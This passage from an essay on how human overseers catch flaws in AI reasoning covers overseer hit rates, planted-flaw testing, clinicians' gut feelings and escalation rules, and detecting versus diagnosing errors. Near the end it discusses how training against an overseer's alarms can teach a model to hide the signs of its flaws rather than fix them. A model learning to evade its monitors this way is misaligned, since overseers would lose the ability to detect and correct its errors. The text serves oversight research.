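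A low rate of harm from AI assistance may show that people are good at catching the AI's errors, or only that it makes few. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI assistance. In 32 observations, or 0.6%, their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's output. That 0.6% is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. The reviewer who approves all 1,000 pieces catches no errors, yet he is also wrong about only 2% of them.

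Reviewers at work may be less careful than reviewers in an experiment. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, published in June, interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise software agents, AI systems that plan and write code on their own. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most never proactively looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. When they reviewed the results, they used shortcuts:

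- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and outputs for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with unfamiliar material.

The last of these is the most worrying for overseeing superhuman reasoning, because it means people relaxed when they knew least. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Some developers also grew more confident when two different agents agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

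Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors the developers caught, so the shortcuts may work better than they sound. They regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything that agents produce. But if overseers will inevitably take shortcuts, an institution should measure their hit rate under ordinary conditions. A hit rate measured when overseers have time to read every page may be higher than their hit rate in a busy week.

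### Planting errors

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage and tells the screener right away whether she spotted them. Her employer can measure her hit rate on the job without waiting for a real weapon. An institution could test overseers of AI reasoning the same way, by taking a proof that a computer has checked, changing one step and putting the altered proof in the overseer's queue. The person who makes the change doesn't have to understand the rest of the proof.

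But a planted change is not always a flaw. In *Tampered ML* (2026), researchers planted flaws in descriptions of machine-learning experiments and asked people with graduate training to check them. Among the flaws they checked, the reviewers confirmed 82 of the 88 that at least two of three leading AI models had caught, but only 52 of the 79 that all three had missed. If some of the hardest planted flaws are not clearly flaws, an overseer who doesn't flag them may have done nothing wrong.

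Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. If he had planted more deletions, every system would have scored lower. Litvak did not measure false positives, so a system that objected to every sentence would have scored well. He also notes that nobody knows how his mixture of errors compares with the mixture in real papers.

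A planted flaw may be easier to sense than a natural one if the edit leaves visible traces, such as a step that no longer matches the steps around it. The overseer could then learn to spot edits rather than flaws. Including harmless edits would reveal this, because she would flag those too.

Planting flaws also makes flaws more common. If an institution adds 50 planted flaws to a batch of 1,000, and the overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, 53% of her alarms will be correct instead of 25%. This feedback may lead her to think her alarms are usually right, although only a quarter of those about the system's own work are. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, so a hit rate measured with many planted flaws may overestimate her hit rate on normal batches.

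Planted errors are better at revealing a sudden decline than at measuring a hit rate exactly. Suppose a manager plants 20 flaws in each batch and investigates whenever the overseer catches 12 or fewer. If the overseer's hit rate is still 80%, this will happen by chance in about 3% of batches. If it has fallen to 40%, this will happen in about 98%. But the planted flaws must resemble current errors, because an overseer may keep catching copies of last year's errors while missing new kinds.

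### Borrowing answers and waiting for outcomes

An institution can also test an overseer on reasoning that she can't follow but someone else can. A number theorist could review AI proofs in topology, which are beyond her, while topologists grade the same proofs. This tests her on the system's own errors and gives her feedback within weeks.

The method can only test the overseer on proofs that specialists are able to mark. For proofs that defeat everyone, the institution has to assume that she does as well as on the easier ones. It can partly check this by sorting the marked proofs by difficulty. If her hit rate is about the same at every level, the institution can reasonably expect a similar rate on proofs slightly harder than those. If it falls from 90% to 70% to 50% as the proofs get harder, her overall hit rate is no guide to how she does on the hardest ones.

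We can use computer-checked proofs to measure how often the overseer raises false alarms, because a proof that passes a check in Lean is sound. This doesn't work for measuring how often she catches flaws, because a proof that nobody has managed to translate into Lean may be flawed or just difficult to translate.

The specialists may also rely on AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged criticisms that AI systems had made of published papers. One expert reported checking several of them with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and another thought a criticism seemed correct but had not read all the code. If the specialists' AI tools miss the same flaws as the system under review, the overseer will lose marks for catching them.

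The remaining option is to wait and see which pieces of work turn out to be flawed. This tests the alarms on real errors made under real working conditions. Some errors come to light quickly, as when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them. Others may take years, and by then the developers will probably have replaced the system, so the overseer will have a good record on a model that is no longer in use.

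Outcomes can also make her look more accurate than she is, because people examine the pieces she flagged more closely and so are more likely to find the flaws in them. Suppose that all 16 flaws she caught come to light, but only one of the four she missed does. Her hit rate will appear to be 16 out of 17, or 94%. The remedy is to test a random sample of the pieces she passed, but flaws are so rare among them that a sample of 100 would contain none of the four nearly two-thirds of the time.

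These methods work best together. Specialists and delayed outcomes reveal the kinds of error the system currently makes, and planted copies of those errors show whether the overseer still notices them. No test can include a kind of error that nobody has discovered, so the overseer's hit rate for such errors remains unknown.

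## Clinicians' gut feelings as formal triggers

Hospitals began acting on nurses' worries long before anyone had measured how accurate those worries were. Many hospitals have a rapid-response team of clinicians who hurry to patients getting worse on ordinary wards. In some hospitals, a nurse may call the team because she is worried, whatever the patient's measurements show. This rule is an escalation trigger, meaning that a given sign, here a feeling, obliges someone else to look. Medicine therefore has the best evidence about what happens when an institution acts on unexplained alarms.

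### Alarm and reassurance

Stolper, van Bokhoven and colleagues (2009), in *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, brought 28 Dutch general practitioners (GPs) together in four focus groups. The moderator asked about the parts of diagnosis that are not analytical and avoided the phrase "gut feelings", but each group soon raised the subject itself. The doctors described two feelings:

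- A **sense of alarm** is the feeling that something is wrong with a patient although the doctor has no objective argument for it. She distrusts the situation because she is unsure how the illness will develop, and she thinks that somebody must step in to prevent serious harm.
- A **sense of reassurance** is the feeling of being sure how the illness will go and what to do about it, even without a diagnosis.

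Both feelings are more about what to do than about which disease the patient has. A doctor can feel reassured while sending a man with chest pain to hospital, because she is certain he should go.

Many of the doctors said that a case "fits" or "does not fit". They compare the patient with what they expect from their knowledge of the disease and of that person. One described patients who always "sing their song", and said he pays closer attention when the song changes. Similarly, an overseer who has read hundreds of one AI system's proofs might notice when a new proof departs from its usual style.

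Another doctor told of a man with a tight chest who seemed very well and had almost no warning signs. The doctor did not trust the situation, and the man turned out to be having a heart attack. He said he would not care if the next four patients he referred had nothing wrong with them, so he would accept about the same share of false alarms as the overseer. But people remember stories like this because the doctor was right, and the focus groups could not show how often such gut feelings are wrong. One doctor said his stop working when he is angry with a patient, and another trusted his checklists more than his feelings.

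Doctors often notice a sense of reassurance only afterwards, if at all. One doctor guessed that he was unaware of it at least nine times in ten. Similarly, an overseer who approves a piece of an AI's work may not notice that she has judged it.

### Feelings about sick children

The most encouraging result comes from a 2012 Belgian study by Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors* (Carter, Roland and colleagues, 2020) reports that the study followed 3,890 children with acute illnesses, only 21 of whom had a serious infection. Doctors had judged six of those 21 illnesses not serious, but in two of the six the doctor had also felt that something was wrong. Acting on every such feeling would have caught those two cases and raised 44 false alarms.

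Only 4% of those 46 alarms were right, compared with 25% of the overseer's. But they concerned children whom a doctor had already examined and judged not to be seriously ill, so each correct alarm would have caught a case that the ordinary method had missed. There were 22 unnecessary second looks for each child caught, which most parents would think worthwhile. The weakness of the result is the small number of cases. The alarms caught two of the six seriously ill children, so the exact 95% interval for the hit rate runs from about 4% to 78%.

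According to *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, parents' concern had the strongest influence on whether doctors had a gut feeling, multiplying the odds by about 27 (95% interval 9 to 80). The child's general appearance and breathing also mattered.

A larger English study gives much less support to gut feelings. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) analysed records of 8,394 children whom 518 GPs and nurse practitioners had examined for coughs and respiratory infections. After each examination the clinician recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, and they did for 20% of the children. Of those, 1.8% were admitted to hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest, and their odds of admission were about 2.5 times as high.

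Turnbull and colleagues then compared children who were alike in other ways, such as age, wheezing, vomiting, temperature and whether the skin drew in between the ribs as they breathed. The odds ratio fell from 2.47 to 1.11, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.89, so the feeling no longer predicted admission. The feeling seems to have been mostly a summary of signs the clinicians had already observed. For instance, they had heard crackles in the chests of 53% of the children who gave them the feeling and 10% of the others.

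The value of an overseer's gut feeling depends on whether a list of warning signs exists. A doctor who can check for wheezing and fever gains little from a feeling that sums them up, and Turnbull and colleagues advise attending to the signs instead. Nobody has a validated list of signs for flawed superhuman reasoning, so for now the overseer's position is closer to the first comparison, in which the feeling carried some information, though not much. The English result also suggests that if investigators worked out what alarms her, they might be able to replace her with a checklist.

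The study could have missed a real effect. Only 78 children went into hospital, and clinicians who report a gut feeling about one child in five are probably using the phrase loosely. Antibiotics may also have kept some of the sicker children out of hospital, although Turnbull and colleagues doubt it. They tried a narrower definition, closer to the Belgian one, that counted only the 242 children whose illness the clinician rated as mild. These children were no more likely than the others to be admitted, but the interval was so wide (0.38 to 4.13) that the study could hardly have detected a difference.

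The clinicians nevertheless acted on their feelings. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a bad feeling and to 26% of the others, and the difference remained large after adjustment. They referred only 3.4% of the children who gave them a bad feeling to hospital the same day. A bad feeling therefore led mostly to treatment rather than further assessment. Unnecessary antibiotics contribute to bacterial resistance.

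The more experienced English clinicians were also more likely to have the gut feeling, but Turnbull and colleagues warn that this doesn't make them more accurate.

In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019) asked emergency-department doctors in Riga for their gut feelings about 162 feverish children before any test results came back. Forty-six of the children had a serious bacterial infection. Qualified paediatricians were 4.9 times as likely to have a bad feeling about a child with such an infection as about one without, compared with 2.4 times for residents, who were still in training. This difference might seem to show that senior doctors' gut feelings are better.

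But the paediatricians caught only 9 of their 23 infected patients, whereas the residents caught 14 of 23. The paediatricians also raised fewer false alarms, in 8% of uninfected children compared with 26% for the residents. Their *d′* scores, which measure how well they told infected from uninfected children, were about 1.1 for the paediatricians and 0.9 for the residents, no real difference in groups this small. The senior doctors seem mainly to have had a higher threshold for worrying. An institution that prefers its most experienced overseer because a larger share of her alarms are right could be choosing the one who misses more problems.

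In 21 of the 23 cases where a doctor's bad feeling was right, the doctor had also noted a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or laboured breathing. This fits the English finding that gut feelings mostly reflect what doctors find on examination. Feeling reassured was more informative, since only two of the 46 children doctors felt reassured about (4%) had a serious infection, compared with 28% of the whole group.

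### Cancer and other serious disease

Gut feelings have a clearer link with later illness in adults. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues had 155 Spanish GPs fill in a questionnaire after consultations with 1,487 patients who had a new complaint (*Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value of General Practitioners' Gut Feelings*, 2022). The doctors felt alarm in 22% of the consultations and reassurance in 75%. Two months later the researchers searched the medical records for new diagnoses.

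The doctors had felt alarm about 59% of the patients who turned out to have cancer or another serious disease, and about 21% of the others. Only nine patients had a cancer diagnosis even after six months, so the 59% is not a rate for cancer alone. About 12% of the patients who alarmed the doctors had a serious disease, compared with about 2.5% of those the doctors felt reassured about and 4.6% of all patients.

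These figures may flatter the doctors, because they looked harder at the patients who worried them. Over the next six months they ordered laboratory tests for 62% of those patients and 41% of the others. Two other findings are relevant to an overseer:

- Doctors who scored higher on enjoying analytical thinking felt alarm more often, so gut feelings do not belong to people who dislike analysis.
- Doctors also felt alarm more often when the consultation was not in their native language (30% compared with 20%). Some of those alarms may have been about the difficulty of understanding the patient, just as an overseer may be reacting to text that is hard to read.

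Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, combined four studies. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling (95% interval 2.26 to 7.94). Results varied considerably between the studies, mostly because of one Danish study of patients on a special cancer pathway. These patients had already been referred, which probably explains why gut feelings were less able to distinguish those with cancer from those without. When this study is excluded, the odds ratio rises to 5.43 and the variation between studies disappears.

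In the other three studies together, 4.5% of patients with a recorded gut feeling had cancer, compared with 0.8% of the rest. But 111 of the 241 cancers were in patients for whom the doctor had recorded no gut feeling. The absence of a recorded gut feeling is therefore weak evidence that a patient is well, and a health service that investigated only on gut feeling would miss nearly half the cancers.

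The next table compares three of these studies with the overseer in the running example. Each feeling counts as an alarm, and *d′* is calculated on the same assumptions as before.

| Who had the feeling, and about what | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms correct | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish GPs: cancer or other serious disease within two months | 4.6% | 59% | 21% | 12% | 1.1 |
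| Riga doctors: serious bacterial infection | 28% | 50% | 16% | 55% | 1.0 |
| English clinicians: hospital admission within 30 days | 0.9% | 38% | 20% | 2% | 0.5 |
| The overseer: serious flaw | 2% | 80% | 5% | 25% | 2.5 |

The outcomes are not equivalent, because a child can be seriously ill without being admitted to hospital. Still, the overseer does far better than any of the clinicians, even though they could see, question and touch their patients. If she were as good as the Spanish doctors, she would catch about twelve of the twenty flawed pieces and raise about 200 false alarms.

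Despite these modest figures, Denmark accepts a GP's gut feeling as a reason to refer someone for cancer tests, and gut feeling became the second most common reason for using the pathway for vague symptoms. Britain's national guideline on suspected cancer advises GPs to trust their intuition but doesn't explain how to act on it. A British report suggested that GPs could use risk-prediction tools to help "legitimise" referrals that are really based on a feeling. Friedemann Smith and colleagues point out that the tools can do this only if known symptoms or risk factors prompted the feeling.

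Some GPs told interviewers that specialists had rejected referrals based on a gut feeling for lack of evidence, and that the patients later turned out to have cancer. Others left the feeling out of their letters or ordered tests that didn't need a specialist's approval. If an institution accepts alarms only when they come with a reason, its overseers will probably behave the same way, and its records will then no longer show which alarms were based on a feeling.

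### Worried nurses

Nurses spend more time with hospital patients than doctors do, and they find out within hours or days whether a worry was right. They therefore come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition.

Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, tested this at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Nurses on four wards scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift, and again if it changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was getting worse. The study collected these "Worry Factor" scores over 31,159 patient-shifts, counting each patient once per shift.

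The nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the scores checked the records, and in 380 cases (77%) at least two agreed that the patient had been deteriorating and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. The figure was 68% for nurses in their first year and 79% for the others. A patient's chance of transfer to intensive care was 0.15% on an average day, 2.6% after a score of 3 or 4, and 5.8% after a score of 4.

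These nurses were therefore right 77% of the time, judged by whether a visit was worthwhile. But even their strongest worries were followed by a transfer to intensive care within a day only about once in seventeen times. If an alarm is a request for someone to look, whether the visit was worthwhile is the fairer test. An institution that scored its overseer only on catastrophic flaws would make the same mistake as a hospital that scored its nurses only on transfers.

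The study's reviewers examined only cases that the nurses had raised, so the 77% is the share of alarms that were correct and does not account for cases the nurses missed. A nurse's worry can also help bring about the outcome it predicts, because the nurse is often the one who calls for help. The scores may reflect deliberate reasoning as much as intuition, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues say they could not separate the two.

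When a nurse's worry rose to the top score during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other senior clinician in 98% of cases, but that person came to the bedside in only 43%. A rapid-response team may have come in some of the other cases. The score was not part of the medical record, nobody had told the doctors and senior clinicians about it, and it did not require anyone else to act.

Some of nurses' worry about patients has a cause they can describe. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviews 18 studies and reduces 170 descriptions to 37 signs in ten groups, such as changes in breathing, agitation or a stalled recovery. The last group, "knowing without a rationale", includes gut feelings and being unable to say what is wrong. Worry can come before any change in vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure.

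Reports of nurses sensing a patient's decline without being able to say why appear in 11 of the 13 studies that explored how nurses recognise decline, but in none of the five that analysed actual calls to a rapid-response team. Perhaps nurses who call usually have a reason. Or perhaps they supply one because they expect the team to want it, and don't call when they have none. In that case, records of calls would understate how often nurses sense decline without being able to explain it.

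Douw and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of rule. In some hospitals a nurse's worry alone is enough to call the team. In others it only adds to a score based on vital signs, so the nurse may have to wait until the measurements worsen too. The second rule removes much of the benefit of an early alarm. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it investigated an overseer's alarm only when an automatic checker also reported a problem, because it would ignore her alarm about any problem the checker missed.

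*Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) examines a São Paulo hospital where a nurse's worry alone was enough to call the rapid response team. Of 4,634 calls in 2021 and 2022, 27% came from worry alone, 34% from abnormal vital signs alone, and the rest from both. After calls for worry alone, 40% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% after calls for vital signs alone.

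The improved outcomes in the title may mean that nurses called early enough to prevent some transfers, or simply that the patients they worried about were less ill. Gentil and colleagues acknowledge that a study of this kind cannot show which. It does show that the calls were seldom frivolous, since two in five patients needed intensive care and 77% needed medication. The data cover only calls that nurses made, so we can't tell from them how many patients deteriorated without anyone worrying or how many worried nurses didn't call.

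Nurses often seem to keep quiet about their concerns. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which many nurses did not call the team even though they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria. Local culture and fear of speaking up discouraged them. At another hospital, nurses came forward earlier after a nurse practitioner replaced a doctor as head of the team. *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service* describes a service that visits patients because of a ward nurse's gut feeling. The nurse does not need to explain the feeling before asking for a visit, and the paper suggests that the visit gives her a chance to put it into words.

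When nurses don't voice their worry about a patient, it can also be inferred from what they do. Worried nurses tend to watch the patient more closely and write more comments in the record, which colleagues rarely read. The CONCERN system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) uses machine learning to find such patterns and turn them into a warning that the whole care team can see. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain of Clinical Expertise* compares this with the old habit of putting a coloured sheet of paper at the front of a patient's chart when the patient's condition was worrying.

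*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support Early Warning System* sets out a year-long randomised trial at two sites, whose outcomes include deaths, length of stay and unplanned transfers to intensive care. *Nurses as guardians of time* cites *Nature Medicine* research on the system as an example of how nurses' continuous watching can help predict deterioration in real time.

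The trial tests whether acting on nurses' concern helps patients, but not all of that concern is unexplained feeling, because nurses watch a patient closely for many reasons they could easily state. A similar system could record how long an overseer spends on each page and where she turns back, and might detect concerns that she is too unsure or too nervous to report. But she might read differently once she knows that software is recording her.

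### Martha's Rule

England has extended the trigger to people with no medical training. At 13, Martha Mills injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. She developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021, after what BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* calls serious failings in her care. Her parents campaigned for a right to an urgent second opinion. Under Martha's Rule, worried patients, relatives and staff can ring a helpline to ask for a rapid review. The scheme began at 143 pilot sites in 2024, and NHS England's *Martha's Rule rolled out to all acute hospitals* (2025) announced its extension to all 210 acute inpatient sites.

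NHS England (2026) gives these figures for the first 18 months, to February 2026:

| | Number | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the helplines | 12,301 | 100% |
| Calls that helped to identify an acute deterioration | 4,047 | 33% |
| Patients whose treatment changed as a result | 2,310 | 19% |
| Transfers to more intensive care that may have saved a life | 524 | 4% |

About three-quarters of the calls came from patients or relatives, according to Social Care Today (2026). Each site averaged only three to five calls a month. Martha's mother, Merope Mills, says the process "is not being overused" (quoted in NHS England, 2026).

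A third of the calls were about a real deterioration, a higher rate than the overseer's. The figures do not show how many of those patients would have received the same treatment a little later without a call, or how many patients deteriorated without anyone calling. England's National Institute for Health and Care Research will fund a fuller evaluation.

Relatives have little medical knowledge, but they know what the patient is normally like. *Patients' gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals' decision making* (Stolper, van de Wiel and colleagues, 2022) reports that Dutch medical tribunals expect doctors to consider a patient's or relative's worry and to re-examine their own reasoning because of it. The paper suggests that prompting doctors to think again may matter more than whether the feeling is diagnostically accurate.

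### What the trigger settles

A trigger lets a worried person start an examination, but leaves the diagnosis and treatment to whoever carries it out. A mother who rings the helpline may be wrong, and the doctor who comes is free to disagree with her. Because the call only starts an examination, a hospital can accept it from people who cannot explain their worry and who are wrong most of the time.

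That is why the same feeling can help or harm, depending on what it triggers. The 44 false alarms in Belgium would have led to 44 second looks. In England, gut feelings often led directly to a prescription, so children whose clinicians were wrong took drugs they didn't need. An overseer's 49 false alarms similarly do little harm if each one sends a piece to a colleague, but a lot if each one destroys it.

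### What carries over to overseeing AI

Several features of these schemes would work for AI with little change. Overseers could have the right to call for a review without giving a reason, and a named person could be required to respond within a fixed time and record the findings. That person should not belong to the team under review. The institution should also find out how often overseers worry and say nothing, since the nurses' experience suggests that a written rule does not overcome fear.

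People other than official overseers could also have the right to call for a review, as patients and families do under Martha's Rule. The man whose disability claim the agency refused knows his circumstances better than anyone there, so his conviction that something has gone wrong is a reasonable ground for a second look.

The greatest difference from AI oversight is that a doctor who responds to a call can examine the patient, take blood, order a scan and compare the results with those of thousands of earlier patients. If the doctor finds nothing, he can wait, and a serious illness will usually become apparent. Waiting does not expose a flaw in a proof. When the reasoning is superhuman and no independent test exists, the person who answers the overseer's call may only be able to read the same text, and may not understand it either.

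In a hospital, the helper also usually knows more than the person who called him. Perhaps nobody knows more about superhuman reasoning than the overseer, but a second opinion can still be worth having. Suppose a colleague with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate reads all 1,000 pieces without knowing which ones she flagged. If their mistakes are unrelated, their flags will coincide on about 13 of the 20 flawed pieces and only two or three sound ones, so about 84% of their shared alarms will be right. In practice their mistakes will overlap, because both may dislike the same clumsy notation, and the true figure will lie between 25% and 84%. The institution would have to measure that figure on pieces whose flaws it already knows.

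The responder may also be able to test part of the work, for example by working through a simple special case of a theorem or asking for a computer-checkable version of the section where the overseer's unease began. If that section passes, the rest remains as uncertain as before.

When a piece of work can't be tested, someone still has to decide whether to use it. GPs can take a middle course with patients who worry them without a clear cause, sending them home with instructions to come back if they do not improve. An institution could likewise release doubtful work for uses that it can reverse, and warn anyone who builds on it. This suits a mathematical result that others can stop relying on, but not an instruction to a chemical plant, where an accident might be the first sign that the overseer was right to worry.

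The number of calls may also be a problem. English hospitals can answer every call because each site receives so few. An AI system might produce a million pieces of reasoning a month, and overseers who gave false alarms on 5% of them would request 50,000 unnecessary reviews. The institution would then have to raise the threshold for an alarm, review only a sample of the alarms, or review only work that could do serious harm, and each option would let through some flaws that an overseer had sensed.

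## Detecting an error and diagnosing it

When a worried nurse calls for help, the doctor has to find out what is wrong before he can treat the patient. An overseer's alarm likewise leaves the error undiagnosed, and how far anyone can correct it depends on how thoroughly someone diagnoses it.

### What engineers separate

Engineers who design monitoring for aircraft and factories treat detecting a fault and identifying it as separate problems. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (Varga, 2017) defines fault detection as deciding whether any fault is present, and fault isolation as determining which fault it is. A typical detector turns a machine's measurements into a signal called a residual, which stays near zero while the machine is working properly. The detector reports a fault when the residual passes a threshold.

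Varga calls isolating a fault significantly more difficult than detecting one. Isolation usually takes several residuals, each sensitive to different faults, so that each fault produces its own pattern. *A maturity framework for data driven maintenance* (2024) gives an example with three symptoms, where two faults both produce the second and third. A mechanic who sees those two symptoms knows something has failed, but she cannot tell which fault it is, however carefully she reads the instruments. Engineers call such faults detectable but not isolable.

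Many engineers also speak of identifying a fault, which means working out its size and kind, though usage varies. *Towards a more efficient use of process and product traceability data* (2018) treats diagnosis as isolating and identifying an already detected fault. *Finding faults* (2021) counts the nature of the fault as part of isolation.

An alarm is a single yes or no, so it can only separate flawed work from sound work. Picking out one flawed step in forty takes at least six yes-or-no answers, because five can distinguish only 32 possibilities. The overseer could try to get them by reading the piece in halves, halving whichever one disturbs her, and so on. If her usual rates hold for each half, she will flag the flawed half and pass the sound one only 76% of the time, and she will do so six times in a row about 19% of the time. Halving twice would narrow the search to ten steps and succeed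 about 58% of the time, which may be more useful. The method fails if the flaw lies in how two distant parts fit together, since neither half contains it.

### Stopping, repairing and preventing

Each of the engineers' tasks roughly matches a level of correction.

| Task | Question it answers | Correction it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is anything wrong? | Stopping the output |
| Location | Where is it wrong? | Repairing the output |
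| Identification | How serious is it, and what kind of error is it? | Keeping the error from recurring |

Step 40 of one piece divides by a quantity that can equal zero. With only an alarm, the institution can hold the piece back. Once someone points to step 40, a mathematician can try to repair it by treating the zero case separately. If the developers know that the system tends to forget zero cases, they can test for this error and warn people who used its earlier work. They can also search the 935 pieces that the overseer passed and may find some of the four flaws she missed, which her alarms could not do.

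The match is only approximate, because a system sometimes fixes its own work when someone asks it to try again. A developer may also know that the system forgets to handle the zero case without knowing what in its training causes this.

### Rejecting and asking again

The simplest way to use an alarm that signals an error without identifying it is to reject the piece and ask the system for another. How well this works depends on whether the system's errors are correlated across attempts.

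Suppose they are unrelated, so that every attempt has a 2% chance of being flawed, whatever happened before. The overseer rejects each piece that alarms her and accepts the first one that does not. With her usual rates, the share of accepted pieces that are flawed is

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.4%

This is about a fifth of the original 2%, and getting there takes only about 7% more attempts. She has corrected most of the errors without knowing what any of them were.

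Now suppose the system always gets 20 of the 1,000 questions wrong because it misunderstands them, and always answers the other 980 correctly. Each flawed answer has a 20% chance of getting past her, so the chance that one gets past her within ten attempts at a question is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If she never gives up, she eventually accepts a flawed answer to all 20 questions, and the share of flawed answers returns to 2%. This assumes that her misses are unrelated too. If a repeated flaw felt the same to her every time, she would either accept it at once or never accept it.

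Her alarm cannot tell her which situation she is in. In both, she raises about 65 alarms on the first reading, and about 16 are right. If she rejects an answer and accepts the next one, she feels unease followed by calm in both. But the answers that she accepts differ greatly in quality:

| Attempt that she accepts | Chance it is flawed if errors are unrelated | Chance it is flawed if errors repeat |
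|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Second | 0.4% | 6% |
| Third | 0.4% | 52% |
| Fourth | 0.4% | 95% |

If the system repeats its errors, she has accepted nearly all the sound answers by the second attempt, so most of the remaining questions are ones it always gets wrong.

Counting repeated alarms helps a little. Her second attempts, 65 in all, would raise about four more alarms if errors were unrelated and about 15 if they repeated. But 15 repeated alarms would not prove that the system was repeating its mistakes. A dozen questions might have correct answers that need a notation she dislikes, and someone would have to examine the answers to find out.

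A sensible rule is to retry once and then pass the question to somebody else. If errors repeat, an overseer who follows this rule would accept about seven flawed answers and pass on about 15 questions, 13 of which the system had answered wrongly.

Real systems probably fall between the two extremes. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had a language model redo a step it had got wrong. It often repeated the same step, so they let it try up to eight times to get a different one. Rewording the question or using another model might make the attempts less alike, although two models can make the same mistake.

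### Why alarms make a poor training signal

Developers could go further and train the system until the overseer stops objecting. But Wen and colleagues' experiment suggested that such training can remove the signs of flaws instead of the flaws.

Suppose an overseer always senses 16 of a model's 20 flaws and never senses the other four. At best, training against her judgments removes the 16 and leaves the four it never penalised. At worst, it removes only the signs of the 16, and all 20 flaws remain. Either way she stops sensing flaws, so she cannot tell which has happened. Her track record does not help, because it comes from work that still showed the signs she relied on.

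Her flags are also a crude training signal. If developers penalise every piece she flags, 49 of the 65 penalties fall on sound work, and the system may learn to avoid harmless features that happen to worry her. Each penalty applies to a whole piece, so if one of its 40 steps is wrong, the system isn't told which one. A person who had found the flaw could penalise that step alone.

Rejecting an answer and asking again also favours answers that do not disturb her, so it has a milder version of this problem. But it leaves the system unchanged, so her alarms on the next batch are as informative as before. Developers who want to learn from her alarms would do better to have someone diagnose the flagged pieces, then train on the confirmed flaws and not on the alarms themselves. They would also need to diagnose a sample of the pieces she passed, or the system would still learn nothing about the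 four flaws she cannot sense.

### Whether knowing where the error is helps to fix it

Tyen and colleagues provide early evidence that it does. They collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, about 53% of the time. People without special training labelled the solutions to most of the puzzles and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

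The researchers then deleted the first wrong step and everything after it, and had PaLM 2 continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when they cut at a random step. Reworking also made some right answers wrong. By their calculation for one puzzle, a model that was right half the time would improve to 68.6%, but a model that was right 99% of the time would fall to 92.8%. They had only 45 right answers per puzzle to estimate this from. Still, a system that is right 98% of the time, like the one the overseer watches, would probably become less accurate if all its answers were reworked.

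The models are now obsolete, but later work has found the same difficulty. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models could not identify the first error in a wrong solution to a maths problem, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models divide their reasoning into separate thoughts, find the first wrong one and start again from just before it. They corrected errors better when they located them more accurately. Smaller models more often picked a later mistake, so they continued from text that still contained the first one.

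Problems often show up somewhere other than where they began. In engineering, *Finding faults* warns that symptoms are often secondary effects of the original fault. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) likewise distinguishes finding the step where an error in AI reasoning originated from showing only that something failed later. If the overseer marks the point on page 90 where she became uneasy, she may be reacting to the consequences of a mistake on page 12.

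*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) measured how much knowing that an answer is wrong helps monitors find the error in the reasoning. Monitors checked 107 flawed pieces of reasoning, with and without the correct answer. A monitor that has the correct answer can often infer that the reasoning went wrong somewhere, and the share of flawed pieces that monitors missed fell from 38% to 17%. But the share in which they found the exact step rose only from about 26% to 38%, and the share in which they pointed to a step after the first error rose from 21% to 35%. They were much more likely to point too late than too early, so a person who starts from the step a monitor flagged should probably search backwards first.

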